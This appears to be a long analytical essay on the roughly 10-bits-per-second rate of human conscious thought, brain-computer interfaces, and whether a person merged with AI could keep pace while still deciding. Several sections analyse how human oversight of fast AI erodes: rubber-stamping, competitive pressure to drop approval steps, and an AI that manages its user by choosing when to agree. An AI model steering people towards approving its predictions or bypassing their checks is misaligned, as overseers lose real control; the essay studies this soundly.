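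All these tasks have a right answer, and the task determines which differences between actions count. Hitting T instead of Y counts because it changes the text, but holding T down for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 doesn't. The behavioural information rate is I = H(A) − H(A|C), where H(A) measures how unpredictable a person's actions are and H(A|C) measures how unpredictable they remain to someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. This remaining unpredictability is noise, and it is zero for a typist who makes no mistakes.

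The senses take in far more. Each cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and one eye has some 6 million cones, for a combined capacity of about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister divide a round billion by ten to get a ratio of 100 million, which they call the "sifting number". Part of this gap exists because the billion includes everything the cones could signal in ideal light, relevant or not, while the ten includes only what changed the outcome of a task. The retina also compresses the signal at least tenfold before it leaves the eye. But even if the ratio were a thousand times too high, a gap of 100,000 would still need explaining.

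A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second by itself, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the limit. The limit seems to come from doing one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although a player who could examine a hundred at once would win easily. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister suggests that the brain may need its billions of neurons to keep switching which ten bits it works on, as a driver does when glancing from mirror to speedometer to road. But he and Zheng regard the cause of the limit as unknown, which makes it hard for engineers to design a brain-computer interface that would raise it.

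### Objections to the estimate

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them, he said, would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

Meister accepts that he and Zheng measured mostly conscious activities. He told Neith that faster unconscious processing is possible in principle, but that he knows of no case in which someone learned or responded much faster than expected because of it. The paper tries to go further with an old experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Their visual cortex adapted to a 40-degree range of orientations instead of the full 180, a narrowing that amounts to only about two bits (log₂(180/40)). The argument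 is weak because it counts only the summary that the kittens' brains ended up with, and because slow learning about stripes is little evidence about the signals that keep a cyclist upright.

But Sauerbrei's objection does little to support the case for merging. Although the signals that control balance may be fast, people don't want to communicate them. An implant that picked them up might make an exoskeleton steadier without making its wearer think any faster.

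Colin Camerer, a behavioural economist at Caltech, suspects that experiments can't easily show everything the decision-making parts of the brain can do. He would like researchers to study much harder tasks that people become extraordinarily good at. Zheng and Meister partly share this worry, noting that a monkey that only has to move a lever in a few directions will show simple brain activity however complex its brain is.

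An independent laboratory measurement was lower than theirs. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a set of stimuli was and how long people saw it, then used people's accuracy to estimate the capacity of cognitive control, the selecting and prioritising of information. Their estimate was 3 to 4 bits per second.

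### How much information speech carries

Speech is the hardest activity to reconcile with a limit of 10 bits per second, because the best-known estimate of its information rate is 39 bits per second. Zheng and Meister note that this estimate does not account for much of the redundancy in language, so the true rate must be lower.

*From "um" to "yeah"* (Bergey and DeDeo, 2024) measured the information rate of English conversation, taking into account how predictable each word is in context. A language model estimated how likely each word in recorded conversations was, given roughly the previous half-minute of talk. "Protein" is fairly rare, so it is surprising by itself, but after "people need to eat more fish, which provides healthy" it is much less surprising and so carries less information. By this measure, words carried 4.04 bits on average and speakers produced 13.2 bits per second. More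 than a tenth of the words carried less than half a bit. The result depends on the model, and a listener who knows the speaker well could probably predict the words better than the model did, which would make the rate lower.

Bergey and DeDeo also found that people hesitate before words that are hard to predict. A word that follows "um", "uh" or "like" carries about 1.7 bits more information than it otherwise would. Speakers seem to use the pause to find the word. If so, part of the delay in speech occurs before the mouth is involved, and a brain-computer interface would have to wait for the word too.

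### Checking Musk's arithmetic

Musk's claim that people average less than one bit per second rests on counting a token as one bit, but a word carries several bits, so the rate needs recalculating. The University of Arizona's *Are we talking less?*, an interview with the psychologist Matthias Mehl, gives an average of about 12,700 spoken words a day by 2019, down from around 16,000 in 2005. It draws on 22 studies with some 2,200 participants. At 4.04 bits per word, 12,700 words a day works out to 0.59 bits per second over 24 hours.

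So Musk's conclusion is right, although his reasoning was wrong. The conclusion would be wrong if words carried more than 6.8 bits each, as they do for a listener who can't use the context. Someone who also typed 5,000 words a day would raise their rate a little, to about 0.8 bits per second.

Under the same assumptions, Neuralink's speech implant carried 7.5 to 15 bits per second, before any deduction for wrong words. The participant reached 75 words a minute, or 1.25 words a second. A word carries six bits if it is like a choice among 64 equally likely words, and twelve if it is like a choice among 4,096.

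| Bits per word | Average over a day of 12,700 spoken words | Implant at 75 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Bergey and DeDeo) | 0.6 bits per second | 5 bits per second |
| 6 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 15 |

The top row is probably closest to what the person contributes, because it counts each word by how surprising it is in context and so excludes most of what a language model could have guessed.

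A daily average is also a poor measure of how fast a channel is. At 160 words a minute, a person speaks 12,700 words in about 80 minutes. For the other twenty-two and a half hours, the average person is silent because they are asleep, busy, listening or have nothing to say, not because speech is slow. Musk compares this average with the terabits per second an AI could reach at full speed. A fairer figure for humans is their rate while talking, about 13 bits per second. That is still far slower than a terabit per second, but an implant that removed every delay between brain and listener would not change the reasons people are silent for most of the day.

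### Neuralink and the telephone

Zheng and Meister call the belief that the mind holds far more than it can express "the Musk illusion". They think it arises because a person could do or think any one of about a thousand things (2¹⁰) in the next second, and since each is available, all of them seem to be going on at once. In practice they happen one at a time. Zheng and Meister therefore suggest that Musk "could just use a telephone", because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through any number of electrodes.

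They apply the same reasoning to medical implants. Most paralysed people can hear and speak, so they could dictate text and steer an exoskeleton with a few spoken commands. A blind person could have a computer describe the scene, which needs far less information than restoring the picture. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who did not work on the study, told Scientific American that conscious thought apparently has a natural speed limit and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it".

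The telephone remark is fair for someone like Musk, who can talk, but it does not apply to a person with advanced ALS who cannot. An implant may raise that person's communication rate from almost nothing to several bits per second, which is enough for conversation.

### Jiang's three levels

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), an analysis published in July, explains why more electrodes help people even if choices are slow, and why the benefit is limited. Boxuan Jiang, a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argues that talk of "bandwidth" mixes up three quantities.

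Interface capacity is how much neural signal the device can record or induce, which depends on its channels, coverage and resolution. Software can tell apart only a limited number of brain states from that signal, called decodable states. A person can use, confirm and express even less. Increasing one of these quantities can increase the next, but not necessarily at the same rate.

If a company replaced a 1,000-electrode speech implant with one that had 10,000, capacity would rise tenfold. The number of distinct sounds the decoder could recognise would rise by much less, because many of the new electrodes would pick up activity related to the same lip and tongue movements. The user would make fewer errors and might go from 60 words a minute to 100. After that, their speed would depend on how quickly they decided what to say, and another 90,000 electrodes would hardly change it.

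Jiang thinks the slow rate is less strange than it looks, because the body handles so many of the details. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times a second which face to turn. Each turn also requires a stream of adjustments to grip, joints and muscles, but these are handled by practised movements, the spinal cord, the sense of touch and the mechanics of the cube. Language works similarly. If a woman texts her brother "Dad's doing the boat thing again", she sends very few bits, but he understands a great deal because he remembers the previous times.

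Jiang also doubts on evolutionary grounds that thought runs much faster than action. Mammal brains have grown several thousandfold in volume, yet the frequencies of their main rhythms have barely changed. One explanation, which Jiang takes from the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, is that muscles work at about the same speed in all mammals, and the brain has to keep time with them. Jiang rightly presents this as an intuition rather than proof. A match between brain rhythms and muscle speed doesn't show how much information each cycle could carry.

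### Authorisation as a speed limit

The last of Jiang's levels depends on authorisation, the user's confirmation of what the software has decoded. A brain prepares many things that the person never says or does. A word may become active as one of several candidates and not be chosen. A person may get ready to reach for a glass and then stop. Software might detect irritation in someone who has not noticed it yet and would not choose to reveal it.

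With more electrodes, a decoder can pick up more of these states. Its predictions improve, so the user makes fewer explicit choices. But the number of states that need confirming also grows, and past some point the user's checking becomes the slowest part of the system.

That limit is easy to estimate for text. Suppose the software drafts sentences from partial brain activity and the user only has to approve them. To approve a sentence properly, the user must read it. Zheng and Meister's figures for reading, 28 to 45 characters a second, equal about 340 to 540 words a minute, or two to three times the speed of speech. The software could go faster than this only if users approved text they had not read.

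Authorising a draft is also different from choosing its words. A person who answers yes or no to a twenty-word draft gives the system at most one bit. The words come out quickly, but most of the information in them comes from the model. A wider connection could therefore let a person produce more words while contributing less to them, as the passenger claim predicts. Whether the person still decides what is said would depend on how often they reject a draft and whether the drafts include what they would have said.

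### Putting information in

Supporters of merging hope to send information into the head as well as get it out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised an objection to sending it in, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists brain-computer interfaces among the routes to superintelligence that Bostrom considers, along with improving biological brains and building better networks of people and machines.

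Bostrom argues that people already have a fast input channel. The retina sends nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain, the visual cortex, specialises in interpreting them. (Zheng and Meister put the optic nerve's capacity at up to 100 million.) A second channel would do little for learning or thinking, because the rest of the brain would still have to understand the extra data. Upgrading the rest of the brain as well would be a far bigger project than adding a channel. A healthy person can also get most of the benefits of an implant by looking at a screen, without the surgery.

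This is a strong argument against sending the brain more raw data, but a weaker one against sending data in a better form. Reading, for instance, is inefficient because the eyes have to move along each line and the brain has to turn shapes back into words. An interface that delivered meanings directly might skip some of this work, but nobody knows how to do that. The cubing and card-memory results also suggest that people take things in slowly even when they can see everything they need. Musk told Fridman that he plays podcasts at 1.5 times normal speed, or at double speed when paying attention, which suggests that people can understand speech faster than it is normally spoken, but perhaps only up to about twice as fast.

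Musk has also conceded that people who received very fast messages would need an implant too, because otherwise they could not "absorb the signals fast enough". Bostrom would reply that the implant would help only if it also sped up their understanding.

Skills pose another problem. Jiang argues that an ability such as playing the piano is a fit between a particular brain and a particular body, developed through practice, rather than something stored in the brain like a file. If a surgeon could copy a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another, it would not match the second pianist's finger length, muscles or sensations. Someone learning to ride a bicycle makes an error, feels it and corrects it, thousands of times, until their movements fit the bicycle. Stimulation might speed this up by giving clearer feedback or by making the brain more ready to change. Jiang leaves open whether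 an interface could write in facts and concepts, which don't depend on a particular body in this way.

### The case for more capacity

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle accepts more of Zheng and Meister's argument than one might expect from the head of Paradromics, who has a commercial interest in the answer. He puts speech at about 40 bits per second and behaviour in general below 100, and he agrees that more sensory input probably wouldn't speed up thought. He writes that even an interface with access to the whole brain could send out everything a person wanted to do over a 100-bit-per-second modem from 1959.

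Angle's best point is that a slow message may still need a detailed recording. A speed camera needs a sharp image to read a number plate, although the plate holds only a few characters. Similarly, the choice of a word may carry only four bits, but those bits are spread across noisy signals from many neurons. Jiang agrees, and thinks richer recordings can make decoding more accurate and reliable even when the output carries only tens of bits per second. This justifies building better implants for patients, but it gives no reason to think that a healthy person with such an implant would communicate much faster than they can speak.

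In *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*, Paradromics also makes a bolder argument from movement. If 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions and are sampled ten times a second, the result is 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. Paradromics argues that the brain must therefore handle more than 10 bits per second, since otherwise nobody could manage everyday movements. Angle had used the same figure to argue that the mind is slow compared with what the body could do. Angle's reading is better, because the calculation treats every joint as free to jump to any position each tenth of a second, independently of the others. Real joints move smoothly and together, so the figure describes the postures a body could adopt rather than the ones a person chooses.

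The company's other example is a pianist who reads the score, shapes the phrasing, listens and works the pedals, all at once. The company says this "far exceeds" 10 bits per second but gives no calculation. Jiang would say that years of practice have turned most of this into routines that need little steering. Still, a concert pianist is the kind of expert Camerer wants to see measured, and the result is uncertain.

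Angle's remaining objection concerns experience. He imagines a fairground game in which the player makes a one-bit decision with each throw, aiming a ball at the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and at the right hoop when it shows a dog. A paralysed player could say "left", let a robot throw, and score just as well, but would miss the fun of playing. Angle also warns that AI copilots take away people's wish to be "the driver in your own actions rather than a passenger". This is a good reason to want high-capacity implants, but it differs from Musk's. A wide connection might make life with a prosthetic arm feel fuller without increasing the rate of decisions.

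### Could there be a faster stream inside?

Musk's argument can still hold despite all these measurements if thought is fast and only its expression is slow. An implant could then read a concept before the speaker put it into words, and send far more information than speech does.

The cubing result counts against this, because Cherry's hands and mouth did not limit his speed during the inspection. The strongest evidence for a faster stream comes from recognising drawings. In that 1956 experiment, people saw 16 drawings for half a second and most could name two. If each name was a choice among a thousand common nouns, it carried ten bits, so two names carried 20 bits in half a second, or 40 bits per second. But people probably kept working out what they had seen after the drawings disappeared, so the true rate may be lower.

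All these tests, however, count only what people later report or act on. They would miss any thought that never reached memory, speech or action, even if there were a great deal of it. Jiang accepts this and treats the amount of hidden thought as an open question. Such thought would pose another difficulty for Musk, because people can't authorise content they can't remember or report. An implant might extract it, but the result would be hard to call communication.

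Meister and the neuroscientist Ueli Rutishauser plan to study epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in the frontal cortex, Neith reports. They will record many individual neurons while the patients do something fast and natural, such as driving a simulated car. The recordings could show what the decision-making areas are doing when people are near their limit, but they would not by themselves show whether a wider interface raises that limit.

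To test this, researchers would need to vary the width of the interface and measure the person's choices. They could start with the grid test for cursor implants, running it with a tenth of the electrodes switched on, then half, then all, and repeating it with later implants that have ten times as many. The score will level off at a few tens of bits per second if Zheng and Meister are right, or keep climbing towards the hundreds and thousands Musk predicted in 2024 if he is. The record so far, 11.32 bits per second, is only a little above the 8 to 10 that Neuralink gives for a mouse. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found 4.8 to 6.4 for a mouse in a different pointing test, so any comparison would have to use the same task throughout.

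A defender of the hidden stream could object that a cursor test doesn't measure it, because the person still chooses squares one by one. A fairer test would decode someone's thoughts while they silently plan a story, then ask them to pick out the decoded pieces from convincing fakes written by a language model. Someone who reliably finds the real piece among 1,024 candidates has confirmed ten bits. If they could do this for ten separate pieces from each second of thought, the rate would be 100 bits per second, well above anything in Zheng and Meister's table.

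## Could a merged person keep pace with AI while still deciding consciously?

A merged person could probably keep pace with AI only by rarely deciding consciously. Each time the joined system waits for the person's judgement, it slows to human speed, and an AI without that delay will overtake it. The system can keep up by acting without waiting, but then the person no longer makes those decisions. Making only a few important choices might be enough for the person to set the overall direction, but competition would create pressure to hand over even those.

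Suppose a woman who runs a shipping company has merged with an AI that bids for cargo, in a market where offers disappear within a tenth of a second. If the AI asks her about each offer, a rival's software takes the cargo before she decides. To win the business, she has to let the AI bid without asking and find out afterwards what she has agreed to carry. The faster connection Musk proposes would hardly help, because the delay comes from making up her mind, and people seem to make choices at only about 10 bits per second.

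### How much a human check slows the whole

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less, because the parts left alone soon take up most of the time. His law is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

where S is how many times faster the whole task becomes. The symbol p stands for the share of the original time that goes on work a machine can speed up, and k for how many times faster the machine does that work. What remains, 1 − p, is the share that stays as slow as before, which here is human judgement.

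If a task takes 100 hours and five of them are human judgement, p is 0.95. A machine that works 1,000 times faster cuts the other 95 hours to less than six minutes, but the five hours remain. The whole task runs 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or about 19.6, times faster. Even an infinitely fast machine would make it only 20 times faster. A rival that gave the judgement to the machine too would finish in six minutes, about 51 times faster than the merged person.

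| Speed-up of the machine's part | 5% human judgement | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 times | 16.8 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 | 91 | 500 |
| No limit | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |

If an implant tripled the speed of the person's judgement, which is a generous assumption, the 100-hour task would run 57 times faster instead of 19.6. Cutting the amount of judgement could speed it up far more, but to reach even half the rival's speed, the person would have to limit judgement to six minutes for every 100 hours of work.

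The machine could keep working while the person thinks, although Amdahl's law assumes that it stands idle. Computer processors often predict which instruction will come next, work ahead, and discard the work if the prediction was wrong. While the shipping owner decides between a job in Rotterdam and one in Santos, her AI could plan both voyages. Planning for every option takes far more computation when choices follow one another, since ten two-way choices in a row lead to 1,024 different plans. The AI could instead prepare only the plan it expects her to choose, and her decision would cause no delay whenever the prediction was right. But disagreeing would mean discarding finished work and falling behind, so she would have a reason to approve whatever the AI had predicted.

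The AI could also act at once and let her reverse the action later. That works for a refundable booking but not for signing a contract or sending out a ship, so those decisions would still have to wait for her.

### Steering ten thousand agents

In September 2026 OpenAI settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Under them, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of some 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

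At 10 bits per second, a person who never slept could contribute about 3.2 million bits in 88 hours, or about 317 bits per agent. The per-agent figure is only illustrative, because OpenAI added agents during the run. At the four bits per word that English conversation carries, 317 bits is about 80 words, enough to tell an agent which approach to try and what to report back. Alternatively, the person could answer one yes-or-no question from each agent every 17 minutes.

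Such a budget would not be enough to supervise the work itself. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, an average of 13 million each. If we count a token as a word, someone reading 500 words a minute would need almost 500 years to read them all. The agents also sent each other 2.7 million messages, more than eight a second, so a person approving each one would have had about a tenth of a second to read it.

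But people don't have to address agents one at a time. A thousand-word instruction carries about 4,000 bits, which takes less than seven minutes to convey at 10 bits per second, and all 10,000 agents can read it. OpenAI's staff steered roughly this way. They chose the problems and asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth and others to prove that smoothness can break down. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents over from other problems and gave them the new solution to work from. Choosing among the four official versions of the Navier–Stokes question takes only two bits, but a group assigned a false version would have searched for a proof that doesn't exist.

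Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as both autonomous and directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions fit, because the mathematicians directed the search and the agents carried it out. When the staff passed ideas between groups, though, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compile each group's most useful insights, so an AI helped decide which findings mattered.

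The mathematicians could also leave the details alone because a computer can check a proof. Putting the agents' argument through Lean, a language in which software verifies every step, took another 17 hours. The shipping owner has no equivalent, because software could confirm that a contract is valid but not that she would have wanted it.

### Does the human judgement improve the result?

Waiting for a person might still be worthwhile if the person's judgement improved the outcome. In chess, it did for a while. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which players consult chess programs, called engines. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov attributed their win to their method of querying the engines and choosing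 when to make them search deeper.

The advantage shrank as the engines improved. The best engines are now rated hundreds of points above the world champion, and a person who overrules one is usually wrong. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to think, nearly every game ends in a draw. A skilled player may still choose which positions deserve more computing time, but that skill rarely shows in the results.

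*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern outside chess. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, measuring differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23. When the person was the stronger partner, the team did better than the person alone by 0.46. When the AI was stronger, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

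In one of the experiments, people scored 81% at classifying pictures of birds, the AI 73% and the team 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%, so the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it don't. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied, and a merged person would want to keep that arrangement.

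These experiments used older AI, often simple classifiers, so they are now of historical interest. A newer analysis, *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), gives an exact condition for success in teams that always accept an answer both partners agree on. If the AI is the more accurate partner, such a team beats it only if the human is right in more than half of the cases where the team chooses the human's answer over the AI's.

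They then examined seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and decided again. In three studies, the clinicians with AI help were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone, and in all three the clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians alone and the condition was not met. When radiologists reading knee scans disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. Their accuracy rose from 76% to 77% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 80%.

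Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts point to a different cause. The radiologists lost accuracy mostly by overruling the AI when it was right, and they dropped a correct answer for the AI's wrong one only 21 times. Five of the seven studies also used simulated AI, whose mistakes may not resemble those of real systems. Teams did better in both studies that used real AI, including one on spinal X-rays in which orthopaedists scored 79%, the AI 78% and the two together 88%.

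People can also err in the opposite direction. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. In another experiment it reviews, doctors scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

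Their review also covers a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have changed a lot since, so they may no longer slow programmers down. The mistaken belief is more relevant here, because a merged person who felt they were keeping pace with the AI might be equally wrong.

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proposes a different arrangement, in which an AI system switches between a model trained to agree with the person, which builds trust, and one trained to correct the person's errors. Teams using this system were more accurate than teams using any other design tested. But the software chooses when to agree or disagree, so it improves the decision partly by managing the person who makes it.

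Amdahl's law implies that checking the AI's decisions slows a merged person down. Once the AI is the better judge, the check may also make those decisions less accurate, in which case a rival that dropped it would be both faster and more accurate. But the evidence comes from tasks with a right answer, such as a radiologist's diagnosis of a knee. It is much less clear that an AI could know better than the shipping owner whether she wants to spend the next ten years in shipping.

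### Proving the Riemann hypothesis with Claude

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has described working with an AI that pulled ahead. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was found with Claude, Anthropic's AI.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from an account of the proof. Alpöge had the idea of combining two different techniques that had worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work towards the right full-scale version. From then on, Claude made many of the surprising moves. One step required a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested making the chain's length the square root of the number of terms, so a sum over a million numbers would need a chain of a thousand. Alpöge wrote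 that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The account's timeline covers less than six weeks, from a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November.

The critic Gary Marcus argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have found the proof by itself and that a brilliant mathematician drove the process. This is compatible with Alpöge's account, since the person who chooses the approach can matter most even if the AI carries out most of the steps.

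An earlier attempt gives Marcus some support. In August 2026 an Anthropic staff member asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis and contributed little beyond encouragement. Claude could not prove it, though Anthropic reports that the attempt produced an unintended new result. The comparison is loose, because by November Claude had newer mathematics to build on as well as Alpöge's guidance.

Alpöge did not need to follow every step for the proof to succeed. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, it came as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. Independent checks confirmed the proof within a day, but understanding it took longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide for human readers written with the help of three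 AI systems, still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. If Alpöge had insisted on understanding each step before Claude took the next, the proof would have had to wait for an explanation that mathematicians were still writing after it was finished.

### Deciding less often

Alpöge and the OpenAI team kept up by making a few choices that a great deal of work depended on. A merged person could do the same. If the AI becomes ten times faster and the person makes the same number of decisions a week, each decision covers ten times as much work. *Humanity's Next Leap*, a Hyperdimensional essay in favour of merging, describes a future in which everyone is the chief executive of a vast company of AI workers, limited mainly by the quality and number of their goals.

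*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three levels of involvement. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, which gives the strongest control, but they start rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. A person "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, but their attention fades. A person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. Only the last can keep up with a much faster system, but they notice individual harms late. If the shipping owner's AI signs ten contracts a second, a badly worded rule could lead to 36,000 bad contracts in an hour.

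The usual remedy is to involve her only when the stakes are high, so that she approves just the largest contracts herself. Suppose that is one contract in 100,000. At ten contracts a second, she would get a request about every two hours and 47 minutes, which leaves plenty of time to think. If the AI became 1,000 times faster and found enough business to fill the time, she would get a request every ten seconds. To have as long for each decision as before, she would have to raise the threshold until only one contract in 100 million reached her.

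A merged person can keep pace with AI and still make conscious decisions, but those decisions become a shrinking share of the total. The passenger claim is right about that share, but whether she is still in control depends on how well the system follows the few conscious decisions she still makes.

### Goals that don't depend on speed

Keeping pace matters only for some purposes. Chess engines have been better than people for decades, but people still play because they want to play the game themselves. Someone who wants to raise children or grow tomatoes can still succeed even if an AI could plan the garden in a millisecond. In Musk's best case, AI would use its speed to serve human wants, which would remain as slow as they are now.

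Margondai and colleagues distinguish knowing what you want from being able to check whether you have got it, two skills that people often lump together as "judgement". They argue that relying on AI need not erode the first, but that the second may fade without practice. Wants change slowly enough that a person can state them in advance, whereas checking has to keep up with the work. A merged person might therefore keep setting the goals long after losing the ability to tell whether the system was meeting them.

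Many goals also depend on what other people do. Companies compete for the same customers, and an army that decides more slowly than its enemy may lose. Even the shipping owner who doesn't care about beating rivals has to win enough cargo to stay in business. Hyperdimensional expresses hope that people will be free to opt out of merging, but also doubt that market forces alone would allow it.

### Making everyone wait

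If no one could act without human judgement, waiting for it would not put anyone at a disadvantage. But each competitor gains by not waiting. Suppose two shipping companies each earn $5 million a year while both wait for human approval. If one stops waiting, it takes most of the business and earns $8 million, while the other earns $1 million. If both stop, they share the business again but make more costly mistakes, and each earns $3 million. Whatever the other does, a company earns more by stopping ($8 million instead of $5 million, or $3 million instead of $1 million). So both stop, and each earns $3 million instead of $5 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

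The numbers are invented. The pressure is also weaker where mistakes have serious consequences or where human checks still improve the results. But rivalry already affects when people start using powerful systems. OpenAI began its effort on the Millennium problems the day it heard rumours that someone else had solved two of them. In the same announcement, OpenAI says that keeping AI steerable may require "more deliberate choices about the pace of progress".

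A binding rule can remove the pressure. American stock exchanges, for example, halt all trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7% in a day before mid-afternoon. No trader loses ground by waiting, because nobody else can trade either. *Hyperdimensional* argues against hard limits on AI because they would force governments to police software all over the world or put every data centre under a global authority. A rule about waiting could be narrower, applying only where decisions take effect, such as at an exchange, a bank or a port. These places could refuse any order without a human decision behind it, however fast the sender thinks. The rule would be hardest to impose on rival armies, where the stakes are highest, because they share no institution that could refuse their orders.

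A rule that forces a system to pause doesn't ensure that anyone uses the pause to think. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Ben Green of 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly could not provide the required oversight, and that the policies could make flawed systems seem safe. The problem would be harder to spot in a merged person, because the approval would be a brain signal and the system under inspection would supply the decoder that reads it. An inspector could still test the system from outside by introducing known errors and counting how many the person stops, as Margondai and colleagues suggest for ordinary workplaces.

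## How much of human thought and action is already unconscious?

People do most things without experiencing how they do them. Someone who says "pass the salt" doesn't feel their brain find the word "salt" or shape their tongue to say it. One reply to the passenger claim is therefore that the conscious mind already depends on unconscious work, so moving some of that work into a machine would change little. This reply is largely right about how people carry out their aims, but much weaker about how they choose them. The best-known experiments on whether the brain decides before the person does used choices that nobody cared about, and later work has undermined the usual interpretation of the results.

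Nobody can say what percentage of thought is unconscious. Popular books often put it at 95%, but there is no agreed way to count thoughts.

### Seeing, typing and speaking

Blindsight shows that the brain can use visual information the person doesn't experience. One patient, a doctor known as TN, lost the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain to two strokes. In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described how he walked down a corridor littered with boxes and chairs, without his cane, and avoided them all, though he couldn't consciously see them. But he would not have fetched one of those chairs for a guest, because he didn't know it was there. Some philosophers doubt that blindsight is fully unconscious. Ian Phillips argues that these patients have faint, degraded visual experiences that they are reluctant to call seeing.

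People using a practised skill know what they are doing but not how they do it. In 2014, Kristy Snyder and colleagues asked skilled typists to fill in a blank keyboard from memory, and on average they placed only about 15 of the 26 letters correctly. They could type letters whose keys they could not consciously locate. But they still chose what to type, and would have noticed if their hands had started typing something else.

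Some small movements happen without any conscious aim. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which eight people counted down from 3,521 in threes while researchers watched for stray hand movements. The participants were unaware of some of these movements, but brain activity still built up beforehand, much as it does before deliberate movements, though more weakly.

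Speech supports the reply best, because unconscious processes help determine what people say as well as how they say it. A speaker produces two or three words a second from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and usually notices the search for a word only when it fails, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue. People often learn their exact wording by hearing themselves speak. In this respect, a language model that picks "pear" for an implant user is making a choice that the user would not usually have experienced making anyway. But speakers also hear the result and correct it ("turn left, sorry, right"), so they keep some control over words they did not consciously select.

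### Libet's experiment

In all these cases, the person could still have consciously chosen the overall aim. An experiment by the San Francisco neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues seemed to challenge even that. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity* (Libet, Gleason et al., 1983), they asked students to flick their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, the students reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

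Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that builds before voluntary movements. A single readiness potential is too faint to pick out from the brain's other activity, so the researchers aligned 40 recordings at the moment the muscle became active and averaged them. Five students provided usable results.

| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
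|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, some movements planned ahead | 1,025 milliseconds |
| Readiness potential begins, all movements spontaneous | 535 milliseconds |
| Student reports wanting to move | 204 milliseconds |
| Student reports actually moving | 86 milliseconds |

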